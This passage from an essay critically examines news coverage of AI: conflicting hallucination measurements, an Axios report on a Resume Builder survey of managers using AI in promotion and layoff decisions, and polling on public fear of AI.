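Measurements from 2025 didn't show steady progress. *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Metz and Weise, 2025), published in The New York Times, reported a decline in accuracy, and a September 2025 report found that AI tools' failure rate at telling facts from falsehoods had nearly doubled. Axios' September 2026 primer describes models that hallucinate only occasionally and are improving quickly. These accounts can all be right because they cover different models and kinds of question, so none of them supports a single error rate for AI as a whole.

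### Managers who use AI to judge their staff

Axios published *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* on 2 July 2025. The stored page has no byline, but phkrause (2025), a forum member who reposts Axios items, kept the credit "Axios' Megan Morrone writes".

The survey came from Resume Builder, a company that helps people write résumés and benefits from attention to anxiety about jobs. According to its report, *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, the polling platform Pollfish surveyed 1,342 full-time American managers online. Respondents had to be at least 25, with a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. Morrone reports the number of managers and the online format, but not these conditions or what Resume Builder does. In a later item, *Half of web articles written by AI*, she did identify the source,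 Graphite, as a firm that helps websites rank higher in search results.

The percentages are easy to misread because they apply to different groups. Of all the managers surveyed, 65% used AI at work. Of those, 94% used it "to make decisions about the people who report to them", or 61% of the whole sample. Within that 61%, 77% used it for promotions and 66% for layoffs, or about 47% and 40% of all managers. Morrone matches the main figures to the correct groups, but CBS News reported that 94% of managers turned to AI for promotions, raises and layoffs, roughly double the true share.

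Morrone found it surprising that 20% of managers let AI make decisions without human input. Resume Builder reported that 5% did so all the time and 16% did so often. Morrone leaves out that nearly all managers said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation. That answer makes the 20% less alarming, though managers can hardly disagree with a decision they haven't reviewed.

The larger problem is what counts as using AI for a decision. Nearly all of these managers used it to create training materials, and 94% used it for staff development plans. Morrone herself writes, under "Yes, but", that managers might be organising data for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT, "Who should I lay off next?" The survey results can't show which. They support the claim that many well-paid managers in an online panel had used AI somewhere in personnel work by mid-2025, but not any estimate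 of how many people had lost their jobs on a chatbot's advice. Proskauer's *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a law firm's commentary, begins with a sensible caveat, "If a recent survey is to be believed".

A similar survey a year later doesn't help establish the trend. Resume Templates' *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* is based on a July 2026 Pollfish survey of 1,000 managers. All of them already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, which the headline doesn't mention.

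### Public fear of AI

Morrone's *AI optimism collides with public fear* (Axios, 26 March 2026) reports on a Washington summit run by Axios, where the speakers were executives, senators and a White House adviser. Despite its headline, the story includes no members of the public. It is useful for showing how the speakers answered questions. When asked about jobs, child safety and rising costs, Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, kept returning to President Trump's pledge on energy prices.

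The only polling in the story is a second-hand claim by Senator Mark Warner that recent data showed AI was less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. He may have meant an NBC News survey from earlier that month, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies. According to Smith's *Poll* (2026), NBC's report on the survey, 26% of registered voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. Of the subjects tested, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular. The survey also found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. A link to this survey would have given Morrone's readers better evidence than Warner's recollection.

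Two later polls support her headline. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll, released four days after her story, in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a larger share than a year before. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) covers an August Pew Research Center survey in which about 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up 24 points from 2021.

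The near-identical 55% figures are a coincidence, since the pollsters asked different groups different questions. Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and a third of the young adults did. If they had been forced to choose, they might have enlarged the concerned majority or the excited minority. The change in Pew's results since 2021 is therefore better evidence that worry is growing than any one of these percentages is of how widespread it is.

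Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's social impacts team, told The Washington Post that some of the heaviest Claude users were also the most sceptical of AI. Someone might use Claude for work every day and still worry about what it will do to the economy.
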